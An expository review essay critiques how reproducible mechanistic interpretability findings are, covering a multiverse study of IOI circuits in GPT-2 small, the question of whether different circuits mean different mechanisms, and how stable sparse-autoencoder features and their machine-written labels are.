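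Tracing variation to its source is much harder when the analysts are people, because an organiser can't change one of a team's choices and hold the rest fixed, as a computer can with settings. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on mapping the choices AI analysts make, notes that identifiable features explained only 2.6% of the variance in the immigration study, which had 73 research teams.

### Ten edges against ten thousand

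Circuit size is a result of the choices on the seven axes, not an axis itself, and it affects the flip rate more than any of them. Comparing only circuits of the same size lowers the rate from 73.2% to 27.5%. Also removing the size class from the statement lowers it to 27.1% (95% confidence interval 25.5% to 28.6%), which is still above the threshold Mahale pre-registered. About four in five pairs compare circuits of different sizes, so more than half of the 73.2% comes from these differences in size.

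Mahale also generated random circuits of each size. These are the flip rates among circuits of equal size:

| Edges | Discovered circuits | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 20 | 489 | 33.8% | 66.2% |
| 50 | 519 | 46.4% | 73.1% |
| 100 | 242 | 57.9% | 65.8% |
| 200 | 199 | 51.2% | 63.7% |
| 500 | 236 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51.3% | 0% |
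| 2,000 | 312 | 57.1% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Six in ten of the discovered circuits have either 10 edges or 10,000. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in the circuit that people found by hand. Most of the circuits in this study are therefore about a hundred times smaller or ten times larger than that one, and few researchers would publish either kind as an explanation of IOI.

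This also makes the 27.5% hard to interpret. Nearly nine in ten of the same-size pairs are either two 10-edge circuits, which disagree 45% of the time, or two 10,000-edge circuits, which never disagree. Without the two largest sizes, the rate for same-size pairs would be about 45%. At 1,000 edges, the size closest to the human circuit, it is 51%. Analysts would therefore disagree about where the behaviour happens less than 73.2% of the time, but probably more than 27.5% of the time for circuits of a size that people report.

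The zeros at the bottom of the table don't show that the settings converge on a mechanism. A circuit of 10,000 edges contains nearly a third of all the edges in GPT-2 small, so it probably spreads across most of the model whatever the settings. Random circuits also all get the same statement once they reach 1,000 edges.

That effect explains an odd result in the comparison with chance. When Mahale pooled all the sizes, random circuits had a lower flip rate than discovered ones, but discovered circuits were more consistent at every size up to 200 edges. Ten random edges can easily cluster in the early layers once and in the late layers the next time, while a thousand spread over the model in nearly the same way each time. The statement about a large random circuit is stable because it describes the average of the whole model, which has nothing to do with IOI.

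Discovered circuits of 500 to 2,000 edges do worse than random ones on this measure. They concentrate in particular places, which depend on the settings. Across all sizes, weighted by the number of discovered pairs at each size, random circuits would disagree about 42% of the time, compared with 27.5% for discovered ones. The search finds something that survives many changes of setting, but this isn't enough to make the statements agree.

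Circuit size also distorts the measured overlap between circuits. The median Jaccard index across pairs is 4%, which Mahale takes as evidence that the circuits are nearly disjoint. But a 10-edge circuit and a 1,000-edge circuit can't score above 1%, even if the larger one contains every edge of the smaller. Given the sizes in the table, about 47% of pairs could not have scored above 4%, so a low median was almost unavoidable. Mahale names three pooled figures that size distorted (the flip rate, the comparison with chance, and a comparison between statements and behaviour), and the median overlap looks like a fourth. Mahale's separate check of which prompts each circuit answers correctly is better evidence that the circuits differ.

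### What the plan could not settle

Pre-registration kept Mahale from adjusting the analysis after seeing the results. The calculations are also unusually easy to check, because one script recomputes every headline figure from the raw results and derives F in three ways, including by comparing every pair directly. Neither safeguard shows that the plan's rules were good.

More than half of the specifications (52.3%) produced no statement. These were spread unevenly across the metrics, so some metrics influence the result far more than others. One of the library's seven documented discovery objectives doesn't run on the library's own standard task. Mahale had decided in advance when a run would be discarded, and repaired none of the failures.

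This was the right way to avoid steering the result, but it makes F depend on which runs produced a statement. For example, if one metric always gives "early" and another always gives "late", half of all pairs disagree when both metrics have the same number of runs with statements. If the first has nine times as many, only 18% disagree, although neither metric has become more reliable. One way to include the failures is to treat "no statement" as an outcome. It would then be the most common outcome, and the flip rate would be about 67%. This is close to 73.2%, so the main finding doesn't depend on leaving the failures out.

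The choice of options is open to the usual objection to multiverse analyses. *ForkSCOPE* cites Del Giudice and Gangestad's argument that most such studies never justify why their alternatives are non-arbitrary. Mahale partly answers this by requiring a published implementation for each option. This shows that someone thought the option worth coding, but not that a careful analyst would choose it for this task or combine it with the six other choices.

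The requirement also keeps good options out of the grid, such as Li and Janson's optimal ablation, which the library doesn't include. Mahale concludes that the measured flip rate is a lower bound on the rate for the field's full set of choices. This doesn't follow, because new specifications can agree with the most common statement. Adding five such specifications to the group that split 5, 3 and 2 lowers F from 0.69 to 0.53.

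The rule for generating the statements is another choice, and its most debatable part is the layer band. The hand-found IOI circuit spans much of the model. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes middle-layer heads that detect earlier tokens and patterns, and late-layer heads that copy the right name. A 10-edge circuit can hold only a fragment of that. Two analysts who report "early" and "late" could each have found a different part of the same mechanism, and a rule that allowed "early and late" might have reconciled them. Even then, someone who read only one of their statements would be misled.

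Mahale's confidence intervals come from bootstrap resampling, which can draw the same specification twice. A specification always agrees with itself, so these duplicates lower the flip rate. This has little effect in a large group, but in a group of two specifications that disagree, half of the resamples would contain one specification twice and show no disagreement. Some of the study's groups had only two to five members, so Mahale reported their results without intervals. Mahale also declined to construct a better estimator, because that would have meant choosing a method after seeing the results, the practice Mahale criticises.

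### When is a circuit fit to file?

Mahale proposes a test that a provider could apply before filing a statement based on a circuit. The provider lists every option that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the code that turns circuits into statements. The provider then runs the grid and computes the share of specifications that give the commonest statement:

$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N}$$

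The statement is fit to file at tolerance α if π* ≥ 1 − α. A 5% tolerance would require at least 95% of the specifications to agree. The IOI statement, at 41.1%, would pass only if the regulator accepted a tolerance of about 59%. The provider must also report the flip rate, the share of runs discarded under each option, and a breakdown of any pooled figure by group.

This test is attractive because a regulator wouldn't have to decide which ablation or metric is correct. Specialists disagree about that, and a regulator is unlikely to settle it. A regulator could much more easily read a percentage, and would know from a low one that another analyst might have filed something different.

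However, the test measures only agreement, so an empty statement can pass. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges produced the same statement, which gives π* = 1 and satisfies any tolerance. A set of random 1,000-edge circuits would also pass. A provider could therefore pass with a circuit too large to explain anything, or with a statement so vague that every circuit fits it. Requiring the statement to be more stable than one from random circuits of the same size would catch both problems. Mahale ran that comparison but didn't make it part of the test. The provider also draws up the list of defensible options, and someone has to choose α, another threshold.

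It isn't clear that providers will need to include a circuit in their documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the documentation must contain, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and information about technical measures that help the system's users interpret its outputs. It doesn't mention circuits, and a provider might meet the requirements by describing the design, the training data and the tests.

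The duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex have also been delayed, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, lists late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing compliance among its reasons. The delay leaves time for a standard to define what evidence about a model's internals would have to show.

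Mahale develops Glassbox, a toolkit that already drafts such documents for Annex IV from circuit analyses, and a patent is pending on that step. The August study doesn't mention Glassbox. Mahale's interest in it probably didn't push the result towards instability, since the finding counts against any document based on a single analysis, although the finding could create demand for tools that audit such documents.

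The toolkit shows where judgement can end up once a tool is easy to use. Its documentation runs ACDC with a threshold of 0.10, whereas Conmy and colleagues used 0.0575 for their IOI showcase. It sets a pass mark of 0.65 for faithfulness and attributes that number to an article of the AI Act, but according to its legal notice, its grades match no official scale and rest on a single test prompt. It can also check whether one circuit's score changes under four kinds of corruption, but this doesn't show whether another setting would have produced a different circuit.

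### One small model

The study is one author's analysis of one task in one model. Mahale considers this the limitation most likely to change the number, but doesn't predict in which direction. A larger model has more layers and edges, so its circuits have more room to differ, but they might differ in ways the statements don't cover.

Mahale has pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160M, a model of similar size from a different family. It has 924 cells and three random seeds, compared with 1,320 cells and five seeds in the original sweep. Mahale specified what would count as a replication or a refutation and promised to report the result either way. No results had appeared by early December 2026. A test on a second task has been designed but not run.

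Other work suggests the new numbers could differ. *Beyond Patching* (2026) found noisier gradients in Pythia-160M than in GPT-2 small, which could make gradient-based circuits less stable. Its own method also assigned no components in layers 0 to 4 to any task, and found that the components serving every task were concentrated in layers 9 and 10. If Mahale's searches give similar results, fewer of them will attribute IOI to the early layers, and the statements could agree more often despite the noise.

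The prompts could also matter. Mahale's earlier paper found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name on all 50 of its prompts. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* found that the model did so on only 57% of its own prompts, little better than guessing between the two names. Among the models it tested, only those with about a billion parameters did IOI reliably. If the choice of sentences determines whether a model of this size can do the task at all, Mahale will first have to show that Pythia-160M can do it on the sentences in the grid.

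## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

A low Jaccard index means that two circuits share few edges, and a high flip rate means that circuits often lead to different statements. Neither measure shows whether the circuits compute different things. If a model has several interchangeable routes for the same information, a new setting could make the search find a different route while the explanation stays the same. The researcher's choices would then affect how people draw the mechanism but not what they conclude from it. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, calls this the strongest objection to the design of the 15,840-setting study.

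### Circuits for rare and common words

The objection comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, in which Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only the words. Each prompt is a string of unrelated words: five words, a sixth to recall, ten more as a distraction, and then the first five again. The model should then produce the sixth word, whether the words are rare or common. The researchers sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition that mixed the bands in natural proportions. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits.

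The circuits depended on the words. Two circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than two from the same band, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words also tended to be bigger. A researcher who stopped at these results could have reported that models use extra machinery for rare words.

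Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the differing edges do. They started with a *universal core*, the edges found in all five conditions. In the largest model, this core got only about 12% of prompts right. Adding the edges specific to one band raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, or 97% as much. In the smallest model, the figure was 81%. Edges that look specialised for rare words therefore help almost as much with common ones. The researchers call this mismatch *phantom specialization*.

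This test may not have isolated the band-specific edges. In all five models, the reported boost equals, to two decimals, the gap between the universal core and the complete circuit. Either the edges unique to one band can replace all the partly shared ones, or the test added both kinds. The result still shows that complete circuits transfer well between bands. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions also summarize the circuits well. In models above 70 million parameters, they recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the universal core lost.

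In another experiment, which used no circuits, the researchers took the residual stream at the last token of one prompt and inserted it into a run on another prompt. In the four larger models, the output followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because in three of the five models the swap worked best at the final layer, where the stream already holds the answer. The swap would succeed there even if the model had computed the answers by different mechanisms.

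### Could these tests have found a difference?

Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two known rules, using a cue at the start of each prompt to indicate which rule applied. One rule was to copy the word that had followed the current word earlier in the prompt. The other was to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup on MLPs.

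The pipeline distinguished the routes in all six. Circuits for the same route had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different routes had an index of 0.21 and got 58% right on each other's prompts, where guessing would get 50%. This shows that the pipeline can detect specialisation, but a route through heads and a route through MLPs differ about as much as two routes in a transformer can. Two routes that shared half their heads would have been a harder test.

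The main experiment could detect fairly small effects. If its 15 comparisons per model were independent, it had an 80% chance of detecting a same-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The comparisons weren't fully independent, because they came from only three draws. The experiment found an advantage in every model, ranging from 1.6 to 2.9 points.

The researchers attribute this advantage to resampling because it disappears under zero ablation. But in the three largest models, adding the edges under zero ablation raised accuracy by less than half a point on any band, so there was almost nothing to measure. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, larger than under resampling, though too variable to be statistically significant. So the advantage may be real. Tests of function depend on the ablation just as faithfulness scores do,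 and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

Transfer was also lopsided. In the largest model, circuits found on common words got 71.7% right on rarer words, while circuits found on those rarer words averaged about 83% on their own bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues think this happens because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges that the others use. Their explanation is plausible, but a user who needs the circuit to work on rare words would still notice the gap of about 11 points.

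They repeated the core tests on subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", which the model should continue with "are". Band-specific edges again transferred well (94% to 99%), and only one model showed a significant same-band advantage, of 1.9 points. But circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band, so there was little apparent specialisation in the first place. The replication therefore shows that the circuits are interchangeable on a second task, but it is a less direct test of whether apparent specialisation is a phantom.

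### Counting edges that the circuit leaves out

The way a researcher scores a circuit can hide these differences. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps the edges in the circuit and ablates all others. *Source-level* evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of a component if the circuit includes at least one of them. Suppose that in a circuit, a head passes a name to only one later head. Under source-level evaluation, the first head can also send the name to every other component after it.

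Switching from edge-level to source-level evaluation raised the accuracy of the universal core, a deliberately incomplete circuit, by 85 percentage points in the largest Pythia model (from about 12% to about 97%) and by 22 points in the smallest. The largest model's complete circuits already scored 88% at edge level, so they could gain at most 12 points. The error would matter most to someone comparing circuits. Two circuits with the same components but different edges get identical source-level scores, so a researcher might conclude that the edges make no difference without having tested them.

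### Right on the same prompts?

Mahale answers the objection by checking which prompts each circuit gets right. On average, two circuits from the grid were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. Two circuits that are usually right will often agree by luck, so Mahale also reports *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if the circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the invented example below, every circuit is right on 90 of 100 prompts:

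| | Unrelated errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 88 |
| Only the first right | 9 | 2 |
| Only the second right | 9 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 8 |
| Observed agreement | 82% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.78 |

Mahale's circuits had an observed agreement of 60.3%. Their kappa was 0.015, which implies that chance alone would have given about 59.7%. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable, so the instability can't be one mechanism described in different words.

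But Bayat Makou and colleagues also found low kappa. In the four larger models, their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts, which is close to what chance would produce. Circuits that are right 88% of the time would agree on 79% of prompts by chance, and circuits that are right 96% of the time would agree on 92%. Kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues take this to mean that errors vary from one extraction to the next without following the frequency bands. The two teams draw opposite conclusions from similar numbers.

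Kappa can't be used to decide between them because it depends heavily on the errors. When two circuits are right on 95% of prompts, a low kappa mostly means that their few failures fall on different prompts. The model may barely prefer one name on those prompts, so slightly different resampled signals could change the answer. Scoring one circuit twice, with different replacement signals each time, would show how high kappa can get when the mechanism is certainly the same. If a circuit's kappa with itself were only 0.1, then 0.015 between two circuits would be much weaker evidence that their mechanisms differ.

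Mahale's pooled figure may also be low because the circuits were scored on different prompts. The random seed in the grid selects the prompts, and Mahale doesn't say whether all circuits were scored on one common set. If each was scored on its own prompts, most pairs compare answers to different prompts, and their kappa should be zero whatever the circuits do. With five seeds and two prompt variants, only about one pair in ten would share both. Those pairs would need a kappa of roughly 0.15 to produce a pooled value of 0.015, and 0.15 is within the range that Bayat Makou and colleagues found between bands.

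### Why the two studies disagree

The studies varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the algorithm, ablation, metric and threshold the same within each model. Their result is good evidence that changing the vocabulary does not change the copying mechanism. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of changing the settings, which are what an analyst controls.

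Their own check with a second algorithm suggests that settings can affect how well a circuit works. At the same number of edges, circuits from EAP-IG kept only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges in those models to reach half of the full model's accuracy. The small EAP-IG circuits perform too poorly to count as another description of the same mechanism.

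Mahale's grid includes many circuits that barely work. Of the 7,561 circuits, 2,981 (39%) have 20 edges or fewer, and accuracy at the smallest sizes is about 51%, which is close to chance for a choice between two names. Two circuits with random outputs have an expected kappa of zero, and asking whether they share a mechanism makes no sense. This explains much of the low raw agreement. It doesn't explain why kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size, including sizes where accuracy reached 95%, although those large circuits make few errors and may also have been scored on different prompts.

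The tasks also differ. Copying a word from earlier in a list may have one dominant solution, while IOI may have several. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied GPT-2 small on IOI, as Mahale did. They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, for a Jaccard index of 4.1%, only about twice that of random circuits of those sizes. Each chooses the right name on every prompt, even with everything outside it set to zero.

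So Mahale's median overlap of 4% is compatible with circuits that give identical answers. In 20 further searches without the penalty, circuits averaged 987 edges, and only 20 edges appeared in every circuit. That count exaggerates the variation, because an edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each search has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. The majority rule that Bayat Makou and colleagues used is a fairer way to look for a core of shared edges.

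Circuits that give identical answers can still use different mechanisms. Chen and colleagues also found a three-edge circuit that gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right on its own. It runs from the input through the first MLP to a single head in layer 10, then to the output. The researchers who mapped IOI by hand had found that this head works against the right answer by lowering the score of names it attends to. Nothing in the three-edge circuit directs the head's attention, so it should attend to every earlier word equally. Because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, the head would lower the score of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher score.

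If that is how it works, the three edges solve IOI by counting names, whereas in the hand-made explanation other heads find the name that isn't repeated and copy it. Scoring by accuracy makes these two algorithms look like alternative circuits for one behaviour, but they would be incompatible explanations of how the model picks a name.

### When several explanations pass every test

In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if enough data would determine it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable. They define an explanation as an algorithm plus a mapping from each of its steps to the place in the network where it happens. Two explanations are incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.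 Explanations are non-identifiable if incompatible ones all pass the tests the field uses.

They made the problem small enough to check every possibility. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Then they searched in both directions:

| Search | What they tested | What passed perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Find the circuit, then explain it | Every subnetwork, then every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates | 85 circuits, with about 536 readings each |
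| Propose an algorithm, then locate it | Two algorithms, against every set of neurons | 159 locations, including some for each algorithm |

The first search alone gives more than 45,000 explanations of a network small enough to draw by hand. No network in the study had just one explanation, and widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000.

One neuron from another of their XOR networks shows how this happens. It is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. To read the neuron as a logic gate, an analyst has to choose a cutoff between "off" and "on". With a cutoff of −0.003 it is a NAND gate, off only when both inputs are 1, while with a cutoff of 0.321 it is a NOR gate, on only when both inputs are 0. Both readings fit into complete explanations of XOR that match every activation, and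 more data of the same kind would not favour either.

Here the choice of threshold changes the algorithm. But the conflict also depends on the vocabulary. The neuron roughly counts its inputs, and an analyst who could describe it that way would not have to choose between NAND and NOR. Méloux and colleagues restricted explanations to logic gates so that they could list them all. Many of the 45,000 explanations are therefore competing simplifications of something that a richer vocabulary might capture in a single description. The restriction works like a preference shared by a whole field, since nobody will report that a neuron counts its inputs if everyone agrees to describe neurons as gates.

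XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so many explanations can fit. Training the network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Stricter criteria may also rule out some explanations in language models. When Chen and colleagues required only the right name on IOI, the least similar pair of circuits from one search algorithm had a Jaccard index of 0.064. When the circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for every token, the figure rose to 0.340, which is still far from a unique answer.

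Larger networks may have the same problem. In a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares 30 recurrent networks that track whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones, all with 100% accuracy. The smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The team tested every possible set, so these differences can't come from a search that missed a smaller one.

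### Which claims hold up

Multiplicity is harmless when the circuits are interchangeable routes for one algorithm, as the copying circuits appear to be. It matters when the explanations contradict one another about what the model computes, as counting names contradicts finding and copying one. The same published claim can be safe in one situation and unsupported in the other:

| Claim | Interchangeable routes | Incompatible explanations |
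|---|---|---|
| These edges are enough for the task | True under the ablation that tested them | True under the ablation that tested them |
| The model finds the earlier match and copies what followed | True | One candidate among several |
| This edge is necessary | False if another route can replace it | Unknown |
| The late layers do the work | True only if every route uses them | Unknown |
| The model will do the same on a new kind of prompt | Likely | Depends on which explanation is right |

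Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic reply, that an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results. The reply works as long as the competing explanations also make the same predictions. Someone who relies on an explanation to judge a model's safety usually wants to know how the model will behave on untested inputs, where different algorithms are most likely to diverge.

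*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to tell the two situations apart. It counts two interpretations as equivalent if the sets of networks that could implement them are approximately the same, so comparing a single pair of circuits isn't enough. A more direct approach is to find a prompt for which the explanations predict different outputs. If the three-edge IOI circuit works by counting, it should stop favoring "Mary" when her name also appears twice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a similar test of the hand-found IOI circuit, in which Nainani and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts where the circuit's supposed algorithm should fail. The same components, with some added edges, still did the task, so researchers had found the right components but misdescribed what they do.

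## Learned features and machine-written labels

Every circuit so far was made up of parts that the model's designers had built in, such as heads and MLPs. These parts can be hard to use in an explanation, because a single neuron (one of the numbers inside an MLP) often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small extra network that learns a new set of parts, called *features*, from the model's activity. A language model then reads text on which each feature is active and writes a short label for the feature. Nobody picks or names the features by hand, so this pipeline seems to automate more of the judgement than ACDC does.

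### Learning the features

Researchers choose a place in the model, such as the residual stream after one layer, and run the model over hundreds of millions of tokens. Each token produces a list of numbers x at that place. The autoencoder's encoder turns x into a much longer list z, with one number per feature, and its decoder tries to rebuild x:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Here z_j is how active feature j is, and d_j is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2,304 numbers per token. The standard training objective is to minimise

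$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\right]$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second adds up the activity of all the features, so it pushes most of them to zero. Suppose one reconstruction of a token has an error of 0.10 and a total activity of 6, and another has an error of 0.04 and a total activity of 10. The second reconstruction has the lower loss when λ is 0.01 (0.14 against 0.16), but the first does when λ is 0.02 (0.22 against 0.24). A popular alternative called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active features for each token.

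Neither version rewards a feature for matching a human concept or being used by the model. Researchers hope that accurate, sparse reconstruction will produce features with both properties.

### Writing and scoring the labels

Bills and colleagues introduced the labelling method in 2023, using GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The steps are much the same for features:

1. Collect passages on which the feature is active, and mark where.
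2. Ask a language model for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give a language model only that description and some new passages, and ask it to predict the feature's activity.
4. Score the label by how well the predictions match.

Bills and colleagues scored labels by the correlation between predicted and actual activity, a method now called *simulation* scoring. *Detection* takes less compute, because the scoring model only has to identify which passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, particular tokens are marked and the scoring model judges whether the marks are in the right places.

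A label can score highly and still describe its neuron poorly. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. They wrote new sentences to match each label and searched for other text that activated the neuron. The neurons were active on 64% of the text that fitted their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the text that activated the neurons. Among these 300, a higher original score didn't predict a better label.

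The original score used only ten passages, five with the strongest activity and five drawn at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, the five random passages have about a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake.

They also tested whether labels identify neurons that the model relies on. In one task the model completes "The capital of Canada is", and replacing the right neurons' values with those from a prompt about another country should change the answer. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Choosing neurons by how closely their activity followed the relevant words worked far better, so there were useful neurons that selecting by label had missed.

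### What someone still has to choose

| Stage | Choice | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Dictionary size | Thousands to hundreds of thousands |
| Features | Sparsity | The penalty λ, or the number k |
| Features | Training text | Web pages, code, text the model wrote itself |
| Features | Random seed | Any number |
| Labels | Examples shown | The strongest only, or a mix of strong and weak |
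| Labels | Labelling model | Any capable language model, with any prompt |
| Labels | Scoring rule | Simulation, detection, fuzzing and others |

The seed is the cleanest test of this list because it only sets the autoencoder's random starting weights, and nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another.

### Same data, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched features one to one between the two runs and measured the cosine similarity of each match, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. The two runs shared 42% of 32,768 features in Pythia-160M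 and 30% of 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B. Adding seeds slowly reduced the share of features unique to one run, but with nine runs about 35% of a run's features still appeared in none of the others.

Unshared features can still have labels that score well. One label, "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.87 for detection, although the feature's partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10. Paulo and Belrose picked that example for its high score, and features shared by more runs had better labels on average. But a researcher with a single run couldn't have told from the label that the feature wouldn't appear with another seed.

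Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in a position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They report a mean similarity of 0.80 between runs for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M. A mean isn't comparable with a share above a cut-off. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the mean would be 0.80, but only 50% would pass a cut-off of 0.7. This difference in measures doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because 83% of the pairs in their data had a similarity above 0.58. They also used a dictionary half the size, trained it on the residual stream instead of an MLP, and compared only decoder directions.

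They also tried many settings for each type of autoencoder and kept the ones with the highest agreement across three runs. This is a fair way to show that high agreement is possible, but it doesn't show how much agreement to expect from a dictionary tuned for accurate reconstruction. Agreement also rose with how often a feature was active, from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common. Anyone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour would rely on the least reproducible features.

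Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect agreement. If two dictionaries of d features both rebuild the data perfectly with k active at a time, then under certain conditions they must be identical apart from order and scale. The theorem they cite uses

$$n = k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

suitably chosen data points. For their toy problem, with 16 features and three active, n is 940,800. They generated 50,000 points and still recovered the true features almost exactly, so the requirement is stricter than necessary. With 16,384 features and only eight active, n exceeds 10⁵⁹. The theorem therefore makes agreement plausible, but can't guarantee it for any real language model.

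The largest seed study is from June 2026. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if a close match appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. They compared several types of autoencoder (JumpReLU learns a separate cut-off for each feature). Explained variance is the share of the variation in x that the reconstruction captures:

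| Type | Features active per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty λ | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

A researcher who raises k to improve reconstruction gets a less reproducible dictionary. The effect is much larger in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where after a billion training tokens about 64% of features were stable with k at 64, 56% at 128, and almost none at 256. The paper also predicts a feature's stability fairly well from a single training run, which would spare researchers from doing dozens.

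Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, found the older penalty more stable than TopK, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. Longer training improves stability, but in the main TopK setting about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

### Where the unstable features come from

Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable features matter less than stable ones. Deleting unstable features damaged the reconstruction much less, even when the team deleted four times as many to allow for their lower activity. The unstable features' labels mostly described word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

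As a group, though, the unstable features of one run covered nearly the same region of the model's activity as those of another. For example, three perpendicular directions can be rotated until no new direction has a similarity above 0.67 with any old one. Both sets still describe the same three-dimensional space, but at a cut-off of 0.7 every feature would count as missing. This is another case of non-identifiability, because reconstruction quality doesn't favor either set of axes. As a remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and trained briefly from there. The resulting dictionary was more stable and rebuilt the activity about as well as before.

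Dictionary size is harder to deal with, because it changes what counts as one feature. Larger dictionaries tend to replace a general feature with several specific ones. A feature for "starts with the letter L" may not activate on "lion" because a separate lion feature activates instead. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds fell as dictionaries grew. In a synthetic test by Song and colleagues, dictionaries with room for 160 features, trained on data with 80 true ones, matched the true features with a similarity of 0.95 but matched one another with only 0.77. Pooling over seeds can reduce the variation between them, but a researcher still has to choose whether to describe the model with 16,000 features or 131,000.

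Fewer studies have examined the effect of training text. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Cho and colleagues in which autoencoders with different seeds learned more similar features when they were trained on text that the model itself had generated.

### Good labels for a model that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the whole pipeline on models with random weights. They used Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, either untrained or with the trained weights replaced by random numbers of similar size. A random model can't have learned any concepts, so a useful score should be clearly lower for its features than for a trained model's.

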